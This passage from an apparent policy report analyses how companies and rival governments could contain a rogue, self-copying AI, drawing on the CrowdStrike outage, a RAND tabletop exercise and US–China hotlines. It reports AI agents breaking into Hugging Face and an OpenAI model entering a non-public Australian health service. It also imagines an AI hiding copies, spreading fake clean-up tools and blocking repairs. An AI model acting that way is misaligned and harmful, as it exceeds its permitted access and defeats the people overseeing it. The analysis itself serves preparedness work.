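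Commercial interests also caused friction in the Conficker group. Data from the sinkholes showed which companies' computers were infected, and some security firms could use this to sell their services. The group stored most of the data at Georgia Tech, which members regarded as neutral, and agreed on rules for access. AI developers have a similar problem. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models' abilities. That may be a legitimate use, but a Chinese developer would hardly expect the same channel to be neutral in an emergency.

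The responder may even have caused the incident. OpenAI's agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in July 2024. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) argues that the break-in exposed deep flaws in the developers' security and in how governments oversee them. When a model escapes, responders need its developer's help, but the developer has reasons to play down the danger, so someone else should decide whether the emergency is over.

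Transparency reports partly answer these objections. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that Anthropic publishes reports on how people misuse its models, along with the numbers of accounts it has banned and appeals it has processed. These reports help outsiders judge a company's general conduct, but they do little for a customer who wants to know today why a server is offline.

Public mandates go further. Sekoia got one from each government that took part in removing PlugX, and ICANN now has a formal process for registries to request contractual waivers in a security emergency. ICANN also proposed a permanent response team for the domain name system, but although it had just helped contain the Conficker worm, it could not count on others to want it in charge. Chris Disspain, who ran Australia's registry, suspected that ICANN had published its review of Conficker to justify the proposal.

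### What AI developers and clouds had agreed by late 2026

The Frontier Model Forum has the most developed arrangement. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so they include the owners of the three largest clouds. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in AI models, threats to the models, and dangerous capabilities, including "model autonomy" (Frontier Model Forum, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026).

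Suppose Anthropic found one of its models running under a false name on Google's cloud. It could warn Google under the agreement, most plausibly in the category of dangerous capabilities. Google's AI staff could alert the cloud division, which could suspend the account under its own terms. Amazon and Microsoft could look for the same file names and payment details among their customers. The agreement does not prohibit this, and all of the companies would have good reason to do it.

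The brief describes no joint procedure for suspending accounts. It sets no deadline for answering a warning, and it does not specify how much evidence a cloud company needs before suspending an account or who decides when the account can reopen. Under the brief, the affected developer would lead the response, with outside help if necessary. The agreement also connects the teams that build technical safeguards, who may not be the people on duty at a cloud company overnight.

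Competition law may be less of an obstacle than companies once feared. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no antitrust waiver (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption anyway, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control, among other threats. Supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). According to Claims Journal, any AI proposal was unlikely to pass before the end of the year.

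The exemption as described covers sharing information. An agreement among competitors to refuse service to a customer is riskier under American antitrust law. Each cloud company could reduce that risk by reviewing the evidence and deciding for itself, though this would take longer than following a common rule.

In August 2026 more than 100 technology companies signed an open letter calling for joint defence against AI-related cyber threats (Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and 100 Other Companies Call For Action* (2026)). On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026)), but Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest clouds, did not. The accord concentrates on independent audits and companies' internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety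 commitments*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

The Forum wants to bring in more AI developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments. Smaller cloud companies matter too, because a rogue AI avoiding the three big clouds could rent from dozens of them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face through one such company, Modal, which is not a member. The Forum could easily start by compiling a list of people to call, day or night, at each of these smaller companies.

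## The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage as a test of global response

On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million machines, which was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines but included many that ran critical services. Hospitals, airlines, banks and government offices had to repair the same fault at the same time, without the warning that participants in an exercise get. The outage is therefore one of the few real measurements of how quickly thousands of organisations in many countries can carry out the same technical action.

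### How one file stopped the machines

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for attacks. The company also sends the sensors small files of detection rules, so they can recognise new kinds of attack without a change to the program.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule, introduced in February 2024, that expected 21 pieces of information about messages passing between programs when the sensor supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule accepted any value in the 21st place, so the sensor never read it. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value there, and the sensor tried to read an item that did not exist. Such an error normally closes one program, but part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it halts the whole computer. CrowdStrike's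 checking software was also built to expect 21 values, so it passed the file. The company relied on that check and on earlier tests instead of trying the new rule on a few machines first.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the file disabled an average of about 109,000 machines a minute, but it did not affect computers that were switched off. The release came in the early afternoon in Sydney but just after midnight in New York. The damage in American offices could have been much worse if it had come during their working hours.

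Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed, because they had a copy on disk. Falcon starts early when a computer boots so that it can catch malicious programs that do the same. Many machines therefore read the bad file and crashed again before they could download the good one. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised owners to restart and to use a network cable, since a wired machine gets online sooner and might download the good file before crashing. If that failed, someone had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the bad file, and an encrypted disk might also require a recovery key. For a cloud server, an engineer could detach the disk, connect it to a healthy server, delete the file and put the disk back.

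It is unclear how many machines needed this treatment. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) reports that most customers recovered by restarting, but a British minister described a manual fix for each affected device (Reeves (2024), in *2024 Statement on CrowdStrike*). If even a quarter of the 8.5 million affected machines needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the work would total about 530,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 13,000 people.

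### The recovery figures

CrowdStrike reported that the number of its Windows sensors online was back to more than 97 per cent of its pre-update level by the end of 24 July (UTC), and to about 99 per cent five days later. This number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the second figure is close to a full recovery.

The first figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it counts all Windows sensors, including those that never crashed. If s is the share of sensors online and f is the share that crashed, the share of crashed machines still offline is roughly

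(1 − s)/f.

CrowdStrike's recovery figures do not include the share of sensors that crashed, which is needed to work out how many of the crashed machines had recovered. When 97 per cent of sensors were online, 3 per cent of the crashed machines were still offline if every sensor had crashed, but 12 per cent were if only a quarter had.

CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to recognise the fault and withdraw the file, without asking anyone's permission. Reaching 97 per cent recovery took about 140 hours. Execution, the easiest step to overlook when planning for an emergency, therefore took up nearly all of the response time. If a rogue AI's copies doubled every two days, their number would grow more than sevenfold in those 140 hours.

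### The response, hour by hour

The Australian times in the table, and the time when the repair steps circulated, come from a live blog by Cyber Daily. Most of them are when the site reported an event, which may be some minutes after it happened. CISA's times come from the log in its *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), and the others come from CrowdStrike.

| Time (UTC) | Since release | Step |
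|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 | 0 | CrowdStrike releases the file |
| 05:27 | 1 h 18 min | CrowdStrike withdraws it |
| 06:46 | 2 h 37 min | Australia's cyber security coordinator says nothing suggests an attack |
| 07:08 | 2 h 59 min | CrowdStrike's repair steps circulate on Reddit |
| 08:00 | 3 h 51 min | Australian officials and companies hold an emergency meeting |
| 15:30 | 11 h 21 min | CISA publishes its first alert |
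| 23:30 | 19 h 21 min | CISA points to extra guidance for machines on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds |
| 21 July, 13:45 | 2.4 days | CISA announces Microsoft's repair tool, which runs from a USB drive |
| 22 July | About 3 days | CrowdStrike introduces automated repair |
| 25 July, 00:00 | 5.8 days | More than 97 per cent of sensors are online |
| 30 July, 00:00 | 10.8 days | About 99 per cent are online |

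Australia responded quickly partly because the crash came in the middle of its working day. CrowdStrike joined the 08:00 meeting and told officials that its fix should resolve most problems but that recovery might take time, according to Capital Brief's *Global website outage caused by CrowdStrike cybersecurity glitch*. The vendor was briefing a foreign government less than four hours after its mistake. By Sunday the government expected remaining problems to last one or two weeks (iTnews' *Gov anticipates 'one or two weeks' of residual issues*).

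In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre soon ruled out an attack, and senior officials met twice that Friday under Cobra, the government's crisis committee. Germany's cybersecurity office was in direct contact with CrowdStrike's staff in Germany and the United States from the first day (BSI's *After global IT outages* (2024)). CISA issued its first public alert ten hours after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file, though it may have been helping privately before then.

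Some information in official alerts did not match the event. Hessen3C (2024), the cybersecurity centre of the German state of Hesse, relayed a Microsoft report that the first failures occurred at 19:00 UTC on 18 July, nine hours before the faulty file existed. Microsoft's Azure cloud had a separate outage that day, and someone may have confused the two. Australia rated its alert "critical", a level that ACSC's *Widespread outages relating to CrowdStrike software update* defines in terms of flaws that attackers are exploiting. Neither problem mattered much in this case, but in a less obvious emergency a wrong start time could send investigators to the wrong logs.

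No cross-border body directed the repair. An official at ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, told Euronews that the agency was in touch with member states and would act "if requested to do so" (Hess (2024), in *What security lessons can the EU learn from the massive IT outage?*). ENISA (2025) reports that EU-CyCLONe, the network of national crisis managers, first escalated from its routine mode in December 2024, over interference in Romania's election. Its members may still have exchanged information about CrowdStrike in routine mode.

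The companies coordinated among themselves. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to work with customers, and shared information with Amazon and Google about what each was seeing and how best to repair cloud servers. Government agencies mostly passed on the vendor's advice. CISA referred customers to CrowdStrike's guidance, as did New Zealand's NCSC in its *NCSC statement on global IT outage* (2024).

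This was enough because one company, CrowdStrike, had the correct instructions and everyone knew that it did. If a rogue AI were running on several companies' clouds and on privately owned machines, each company might have a different partial remedy, and someone would have to choose among them or combine them.

### Fake repairs

When CISA published its first alert, it had already seen criminals exploit the outage for phishing. By 01:45 UTC on 20 July, CrowdStrike had found a malicious file that used the outage as bait for the company's customers in Latin America. Over the next ten days, CrowdStrike described a fake recovery manual and a fake Falcon update, both of which installed information-stealing programs, and a fake crash-reporting tool aimed at a German organisation.

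Australia's cyber intelligence agency warned of "malicious websites and unofficial code", as quoted in Deccan Herald's *Australia warns of malicious websites after cyber outage due to CrowdStrike update*. Some unofficial code may come from volunteers who want to help, but a tired technician with hundreds of computers to repair can't easily distinguish it from malicious code. CrowdStrike also kept its first alert behind a customer login, so people without one had to rely on copies posted on Reddit. A public page at a known address would have been a safer source.

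These criminals were only taking advantage of an accident. A rogue AI could prepare a fake clean-up tool before the emergency became public and use it to install more copies of itself.

### What an attack would change

The responders were lucky in several ways. The fault was easy to see because affected computers showed a blue error screen, whereas a machine running a hidden copy of an AI might seem normal. The damage also stopped growing at 05:27, and repaired machines stayed repaired. Owners who removed an AI from their computers might have to remove it again the next day if they had not found how it got in.

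CrowdStrike admitted that it had caused the outage and had a strong incentive to help fix it. By contrast, linking OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face break-in took nine days, even though both companies cooperated. An AI resisting containment could also disrupt the repair, for instance by blocking the servers that distribute the corrected file.

Most communications kept working during the July 2024 outage, though the Congressional Research Service lists emergency call centres and alert systems among the services that failed in some places. A hostile event might disrupt communications more. During 2024 ENISA moved EU-CyCLONe's tools to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which it says made them more resilient. That is probably true in normal conditions, but if responders had to shut down part of Azure to contain an AI, they might also cut off Europe's crisis managers from these tools.

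SC Media's *Black Hat Keynote* (2024) quotes a speaker at an August 2024 security conference who called the outage "an interesting lesson for the bad guys".

In other respects, containing an AI could be easier than recovering from this outage. CrowdStrike's customers had to get crashed machines working again, while containment may only require switching machines off. A cloud company can stop a rented server from a control panel without starting Windows on it. If the AI needs large data centres, a few companies with engineers on duty at all hours would do the work, rather than thousands of hospitals and shops. The outage therefore overstates how hard containment would be in that case.

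The outage may be too optimistic a guide to containing an AI that runs on office computers and household devices. CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, many of which have technical staff. Small businesses without such staff were among the worst affected in Britain, according to Reeves, and most households would have even less help.

A badly designed clean-up could also cause an outage of this kind. If responders sent millions of computers a removal tool that stopped them from starting, the owners would have to repair them by hand, as in July 2024, but during an attack.

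### Reforms and what they cost in speed

CrowdStrike corrected the miscount, made the sensor check the length of its list before reading it, and hired two outside firms to review its code. It also began to release rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines and continuing only if they keep working normally. Customers can now choose when and where to accept new rules. Previously they could delay new versions of the sensor, but not the rapid rule updates.

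Releasing updates in stages makes accidents much smaller. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of the machines and waited half an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But the same channel could deliver a rule that blocks a rogue AI, and every pause would then give the AI more time to spread. If its copies doubled every six hours, a single half-hour pause would let their number grow by 6 per cent, which seems acceptable if it avoids a worldwide crash. Three pauses of two hours each would let the number double. Customers who had chosen to receive updates late would be exposed for longer still. Security firms could agree in advance on a shorter emergency sequence that includes one brief, mandatory test on real machines.

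In 2025 Microsoft introduced quick machine recovery, which lets a Windows computer that keeps crashing start a small recovery system, connect to the internet and look for a fix from Microsoft. This could have spared many technicians a trip in 2024 if the machine could get online and the owner had enabled the feature. Microsoft also began testing a way for security products to run outside the kernel, so that an error in one would be less likely to stop the whole computer.

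Governments changed less, and none of their measures gave anyone authority to direct a repair across borders. The BSI set itself goals with dates, including that Windows should always be able to start at least in a safe mode, and planned to review CrowdStrike's testing with foreign partner agencies. Britain promised to study the lessons and pointed to a cybersecurity bill it had announced before the outage. In the United States, a congressional committee asked for CrowdStrike's chief executive, but the company sent Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president, and a subcommittee questioned him in September (House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024)).

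### Faster repairs in 2025

Several large outages in late 2025 ended sooner than the CrowdStrike outage. On 20 October a fault in the system that manages internet addresses for an Amazon database service in Virginia disrupted banks, games and messaging apps in many countries. Amazon repaired the database in under three hours, but the knock-on failures lasted about 15 hours. On 18 November Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, sent its servers a file that had grown too large for them to handle. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

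Both companies could make the repair on their own servers, without needing thousands of customers to fix theirs. Their speed is good evidence that a large operator can act fast on equipment it controls, but little evidence that governments or companies had become better at acting together.

Identifying the cause was still difficult. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which was hosted externally, happened to fail at the same time. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare caused another outage, of about 25 minutes, while hurrying to protect customers against a newly disclosed software flaw. It had made one of the changes through a system that updated all its servers within seconds rather than in stages.

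## Whether rival states would cooperate or suspect an attack

Suppose the US government asks China to disconnect a group of data centres in Guizhou province within six hours, because copies of a rogue AI are running there. Chinese officials could use callbacks and digital signatures to check quickly that the request came from Washington, but not whether Washington was telling the truth. A government that wanted to cripple Chinese computing before a military operation might send the same request through the same channel, with a valid signature. Any engineers it offered to send to help might be spies.

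China might also blame the United States for what the AI had already done. If an American company had built the AI, officials in Beijing could suspect that the AI's attacks were American operations and that the rogue AI was a cover story. American officials could think the same about a Chinese model. But a model's country of origin is weak evidence of who is using it, since anyone can download some of the best Chinese models and run them outside China.

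Allies may find it easier than rivals to believe that an intrusion was an accident. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026 during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's systems instead, Beijing would have had little evidence beyond the company's word that the intrusion wasn't deliberate.

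### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how Americans with experience of government and AI policy handled a simulated AI emergency. The researchers ran the same two-hour exercise, called "Robot Insurgency", four times over two months starting in spring 2025. Each time, a different group of 11 to 14 people played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of cabinet-level officials that advises the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group was all officials, and another had only one.

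In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. By the second turn, set a week later, investigators had confirmed that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through systems worldwide and seizing factories, and their motives were unknown.

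What the players wanted to do depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Essential partner |

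The players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while seeking its close cooperation. A wrong guess in the first week could also have undermined the response in the second. If American ships had already been heading for Taiwan, a request that China disconnect its networks would have looked like part of the same operation.

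Waiting for a firm answer about who was responsible was also dangerous, because uncertainty about further attacks pushed the players towards more aggressive responses and the AI would have kept spreading. The players therefore looked for measures that made sense whatever the answer, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications.

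All four groups thought a back channel to China about rogue AI would help if it were set up before any crisis. Players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos. Doing both at once would be hard, because Beijing could mistake US military movements meant as deterrence for preparations for an attack.

Nobody played China, so the exercise can't show whether Beijing would have answered the back channel or believed what it heard. The organisers also settled attribution themselves in the second turn, when real officials might still be arguing over it. They did not give different groups different suspects, which would have let them measure how much suspicion changed the decisions. Still, attribution mattered in every run, even though the groups had quite different backgrounds. RAND may repeat the exercise with players who can identify the attacker quickly, to see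 whether faster attribution leads to better decisions.

American officials faced a milder version of the first turn in November 2026. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) lists a daylong Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights, failures at banks and trouble with the National Security Agency's internal systems, all within little more than a week. Officials found no evidence that the incidents were connected or malicious, and blamed the halt to flights on an upgrade of old equipment. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was preparing for meetings with the Chinese and Russian presidents, said there was no information pointing to a malign actor (Associated Press, *Rubio says there's 'zero' information*, 2026). The officials were probably right, but it took nine days to link OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so a lack of evidence in the first week is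 only mildly reassuring.

### When a state should comply

A government that receives a request to disconnect faces the same kind of choice as an engineer asked to block an address, but with far more at stake. Let p be its estimate of the probability that the emergency is real, L_D the loss from obeying a ruse, and L_R the loss from ignoring a real emergency. The government should comply if

p > L_D/(L_D + L_R).

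If L_R is four times L_D, the threshold is 20 per cent. Chinese officials who initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that the American story is true should therefore refuse. Suppose they then receive evidence that is three times as likely to appear in a real emergency as in a ruse. The odds of a real emergency rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which makes p 25 per cent, so they should comply.

More generally, the evidence has to be at least r times likelier in a real emergency, where

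r = (L_D/L_R) × (1 − p)/p

and p is the estimate before the evidence arrives. The table gives r for several cases.

| Initial estimate that the emergency is real | L_R equal to L_D | L_R four times L_D | L_R 20 times L_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 25 | 5 |
| 10% | 9 | 2.3 | No evidence needed |
| 30% | 2.3 | No evidence needed | No evidence needed |

The losses might be equal during a standoff over Taiwan, when China could lose a war if its networks went down. A request to block a few hundred addresses for an hour might belong in the last column, because China would lose little by obeying a false one. The United States could therefore get more cooperation by starting with a narrow, temporary filter and asking for more once Chinese engineers had seen whether the attacks subsided. However, a fast-spreading AI might not leave time for many rounds of requests.

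L_R should include only the harm that complying would prevent. If India and Russia refuse to act, copies of the AI can spread back into China from there, so China gains less from cutting itself off and needs to be surer that the emergency is real before doing so. Each government would therefore want to know what the others were doing before it decided, and they could all end up waiting for one another.

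Officials may also weigh the losses differently than their country would. An official who is tricked by the Americans into disconnecting a data centre may lose their career, while one who waits for instructions along with everybody else probably won't. Refusal is therefore more likely than the formula implies, particularly in a system that punishes officials for acting without authorisation.

### Evidence that reveals few secrets

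The best evidence would be hard to fake and would reveal little about how the sender obtained it. An intercepted message might persuade China, but it could also show which Chinese networks American spies had entered.

Lists of file names, addresses and stolen passwords are more promising. Chinese engineers could search their own logs for them without sharing the results. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their incidents in a similar way, by finding that they both held the same credentials. A sceptical official could reply that the Americans had planted the files. But if the engineers captured a copy of the AI and watched it break into new machines on an isolated test network, they would know that the danger was real, even if they did not know who had released it.

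The requesting government could also support its claim by acting on its own systems first. If the United States disconnected its own affected data centres, monitors in other countries could see many of the routes disappear, because routing announcements are largely public. A government that was lying could do the same, but it would have to give up valuable computing capacity. The disconnection would also reduce China's fear of being the only country without its computers. But if the American data centres were full of copies of the AI anyway, shutting them down would not prove that the ones in Guizhou were affected.

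Reports from countries that both sides trust could also help show that the emergency is real. If response teams in Switzerland, Brazil and Singapore each found the same AI independently, the United States could have staged the emergency only by deceiving or recruiting all three. Their reports would add little if they all relied on the same American warning.

The AI's developer could also help identify it without giving away the model. The developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's file, and Chinese engineers could compare it with the hash of a captured copy. A match would show that the files were identical. If the AI had altered or compressed its own file, the hashes would differ, so a mismatch would not rule out that the AI came from this developer.

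If a copy of a leading American model is running on Chinese servers, Chinese laboratories may want to keep it, and the American government may suspect that they will. A request to delete every copy would then look like an attempt to protect a trade secret. China could have good reasons to refuse even if it fully believed the warnings about the danger.

### Shared danger and old grievances

The simplest argument for cooperation is that a rogue AI would threaten both China and the United States. Chinese hospitals and banks depend on computers as much as American ones do, and neither government could count on being spared. China's domain registry also helped against Conficker in 2009, though that was an easier request because blocking unregistered domain names required little of China.

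Rivals can prepare together without sharing their most sensitive work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, compares areas of research by whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It finds that shared protocols and ways to verify claims about AI systems may be suitable for cooperation. The paper is about research rather than emergencies, but work in both areas could also help in an emergency. A common format for incident reports would save time, and a reliable way to verify shutdowns would let each side confirm that the other's data centres had stopped running a model as promised.

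The American and Chinese governments have reasons to suspect each other, and officials on both sides have learned to treat the other's statements about cyberattacks as propaganda. In 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into American infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a conflict. A Chinese government agency called the story an American fabrication. In October 2025, China accused the National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

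American export policy adds another reason for suspicion. In the week of the November summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called American leadership in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A request to switch off servers that a Shenzhen firm rents in Singapore would therefore resemble what the United States was already trying to do for commercial and military reasons.

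Some strategists even recommend that states be ready to sabotage one another's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sought dominance through AI could expect its rivals to disable its project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. Rivals would have a motive whether they expected the project to succeed or its makers to lose control of it.

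If governments think this way, a request to shut down a data centre looks like an easy form of sabotage. A state that had lost control of an AI might also hesitate to admit it, because the admission could invite an attack on its other AI projects. But fear of sabotage could also encourage early warnings, because a government that told its rivals about an accident and showed it was responding would give them less reason to intervene. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on how rivals treated the first government to admit losing control.

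### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel for warnings about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The talks did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) stated that afternoon that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement, but the White House announced the channel within hours.

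*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' descriptions of the deal, which use almost the same words. Each announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents. The American version covers "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese version covers "AI incidents". The difference is probably only in wording, but if the American side took its term literally, an outbreak of small, self-copying models might not seem to count as an incident.

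The White House expected the next exchange "by" November and China expected it "in" November, but it is unclear whether it took place. On 10 November, Bessent expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account, quotes Xi supporting closer coordination on AI security risks. Neither it nor Bessent's account in AsiaOne mentions a round of the dialogue or the channel. Officials may have met without publicity, and the leaders were due to meet again in mid-December.

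Bessent reported one agreement from Shenzhen, that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. The agreement could lend some support to a government's claim that nobody ordered an AI's attack, but it could also give a convenient excuse to a government that did order one.

Neither side has said publicly who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what the recipient should do afterwards. Trade officials have led the talks, which is the best clue to the staffing. China's commerce ministry said the countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and science officials led an earlier attempt at dialogue, meeting in Geneva in May 2024. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the change has an advantage because the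 trade teams meet often and their channel is relatively stable.

If rival states share alerts through their trade negotiators, the negotiators would have to pass each alert to the people who run networks, and a tariff dispute could interrupt the negotiators' meetings. Each side would still need an engineer on duty at all hours who could read a list of network addresses.

The lack of shared criteria for reporting an incident may matter even more. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without such criteria, either side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. It is unclear from public information whether OpenAI's entry into the Australian service would have been reportable if the service had been Chinese. A low reporting threshold would produce many routine alerts, which would keep staff in practice but might lead them to ignore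 the channel. With a high threshold, staff might first use the channel in the middle of a crisis.

### What happened on earlier hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. An AI that doubled every six hours would have nearly quadrupled in that time. Later links were faster, but their record is mixed.

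| Date | Parties | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 1967 | United States and Soviet Union | During the Six-Day War they exchanged about 20 messages. After Israel attacked an American ship, Washington explained in advance why its warplanes were flying towards it |
| April 2001 | United States and China | A Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, and American officials spent hours trying to reach Chinese counterparts who did not answer |
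| October 2016 | United States and Russia | Washington used a channel for cyber incidents, created in 2013, to warn Moscow against interfering in its election, and reportedly got a noncommittal reply |
| October 2020 and January 2021 | United States and China | General Mark Milley called his Chinese counterpart to reassure him that the United States was not about to attack |
| February 2023 | United States and China | American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart |

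The messages that worked let one side explain its own behaviour. In 1967 the Soviet Union could see the American planes, and the United States gave an innocent explanation that fitted what the Soviets saw. A warning that an American AI had escaped would be similar. A request that China shut down its data centres would be closer to the 2016 message, in which one side told the other what to do.

Calls have also failed because one side refused to talk in protest. After the balloon incident, China said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, and it did not agree to resume them until November 2023. Russia says the United States closed the two countries' cybersecurity channel after the invasion of Ukraine.

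China would have a much stronger reason to answer a call about a rogue AI, since it would be in danger itself, but officials who refuse to answer won't find out what the call is about. A written message arrives even if nobody wants to talk, and experts can read it before their leaders have decided how to reply. The 1963 hotline carried text for similar reasons, and its operators sent test messages every hour.

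Those tests showed only that the equipment worked and that someone was there. Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to get used to talking before the first AI crisis. The two governments are already working to speed up their military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Reporting minor incidents over the AI channel would give both sides regular practice and a record of whether the other's warnings had turned out to be true. Each would then have a better initial estimate of p when a serious warning arrived.

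## Emergency authority delegated in advance in aviation, markets and health

Rival governments may need days to decide whether they believe a warning, and one that does must still find someone with the power to act. Aviation, stock markets and public health partly avoid this delay through pre-delegated authority, which is power given in advance to a named person or automatic rule to take a defined emergency measure without further approval. On 11 September 2001, a manager at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered every civilian aircraft in the country to land. American stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices fall far enough. The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international emergency under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state.

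| Question | US air traffic, 11 September 2001 | US stock market circuit breakers | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | A manager's judgement, after three crashes | A fall of 7, 13 or 20 per cent in the S&P 500 share index | A report from a state or another source, which the director-general then assesses |
| Who decides? | The FAA's national operations manager | Nobody on the day, because the exchanges adopted the rule beforehand | The director-general, after consulting the affected state and a committee |
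| What measure follows? | All aircraft land | Trading stops for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20 per cent | Non-binding recommendations |
| How does it end? | By government decision, after two days for airlines | Automatically | Recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general extends them |
| Who bears the cost? | Airlines and passengers, then partly taxpayers | Traders who cannot buy or sell | Often the reporting country, through lost travel and trade |

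### Grounding every aircraft

On 11 September 2001, air traffic controllers in Boston knew by 8:25 am that an American Airlines flight had been hijacked. The plane hit the World Trade Center in New York at 8:46, and a second airliner hit it at 9:03. The control centre for New York then closed its own airspace. The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official inquiry into the attacks, explained at a hearing that the New York centre was one of 22 regional centres that worked with the national Command Center of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A Command Center manager asked FAA headquarters whether to stop all take-offs nationwide. Executives were still discussing this when the Command Center gave the order itself at 9:25.

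At 9:42 the Command Center learned from the news that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager, told all FAA facilities to land every aircraft at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before. Norman Mineta, the transport secretary, recalled giving a similar one a few minutes later. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident, and by about 12:15 pm, two and a half hours after Sliney's order, the sky over the mainland United States was clear of civilian traffic.

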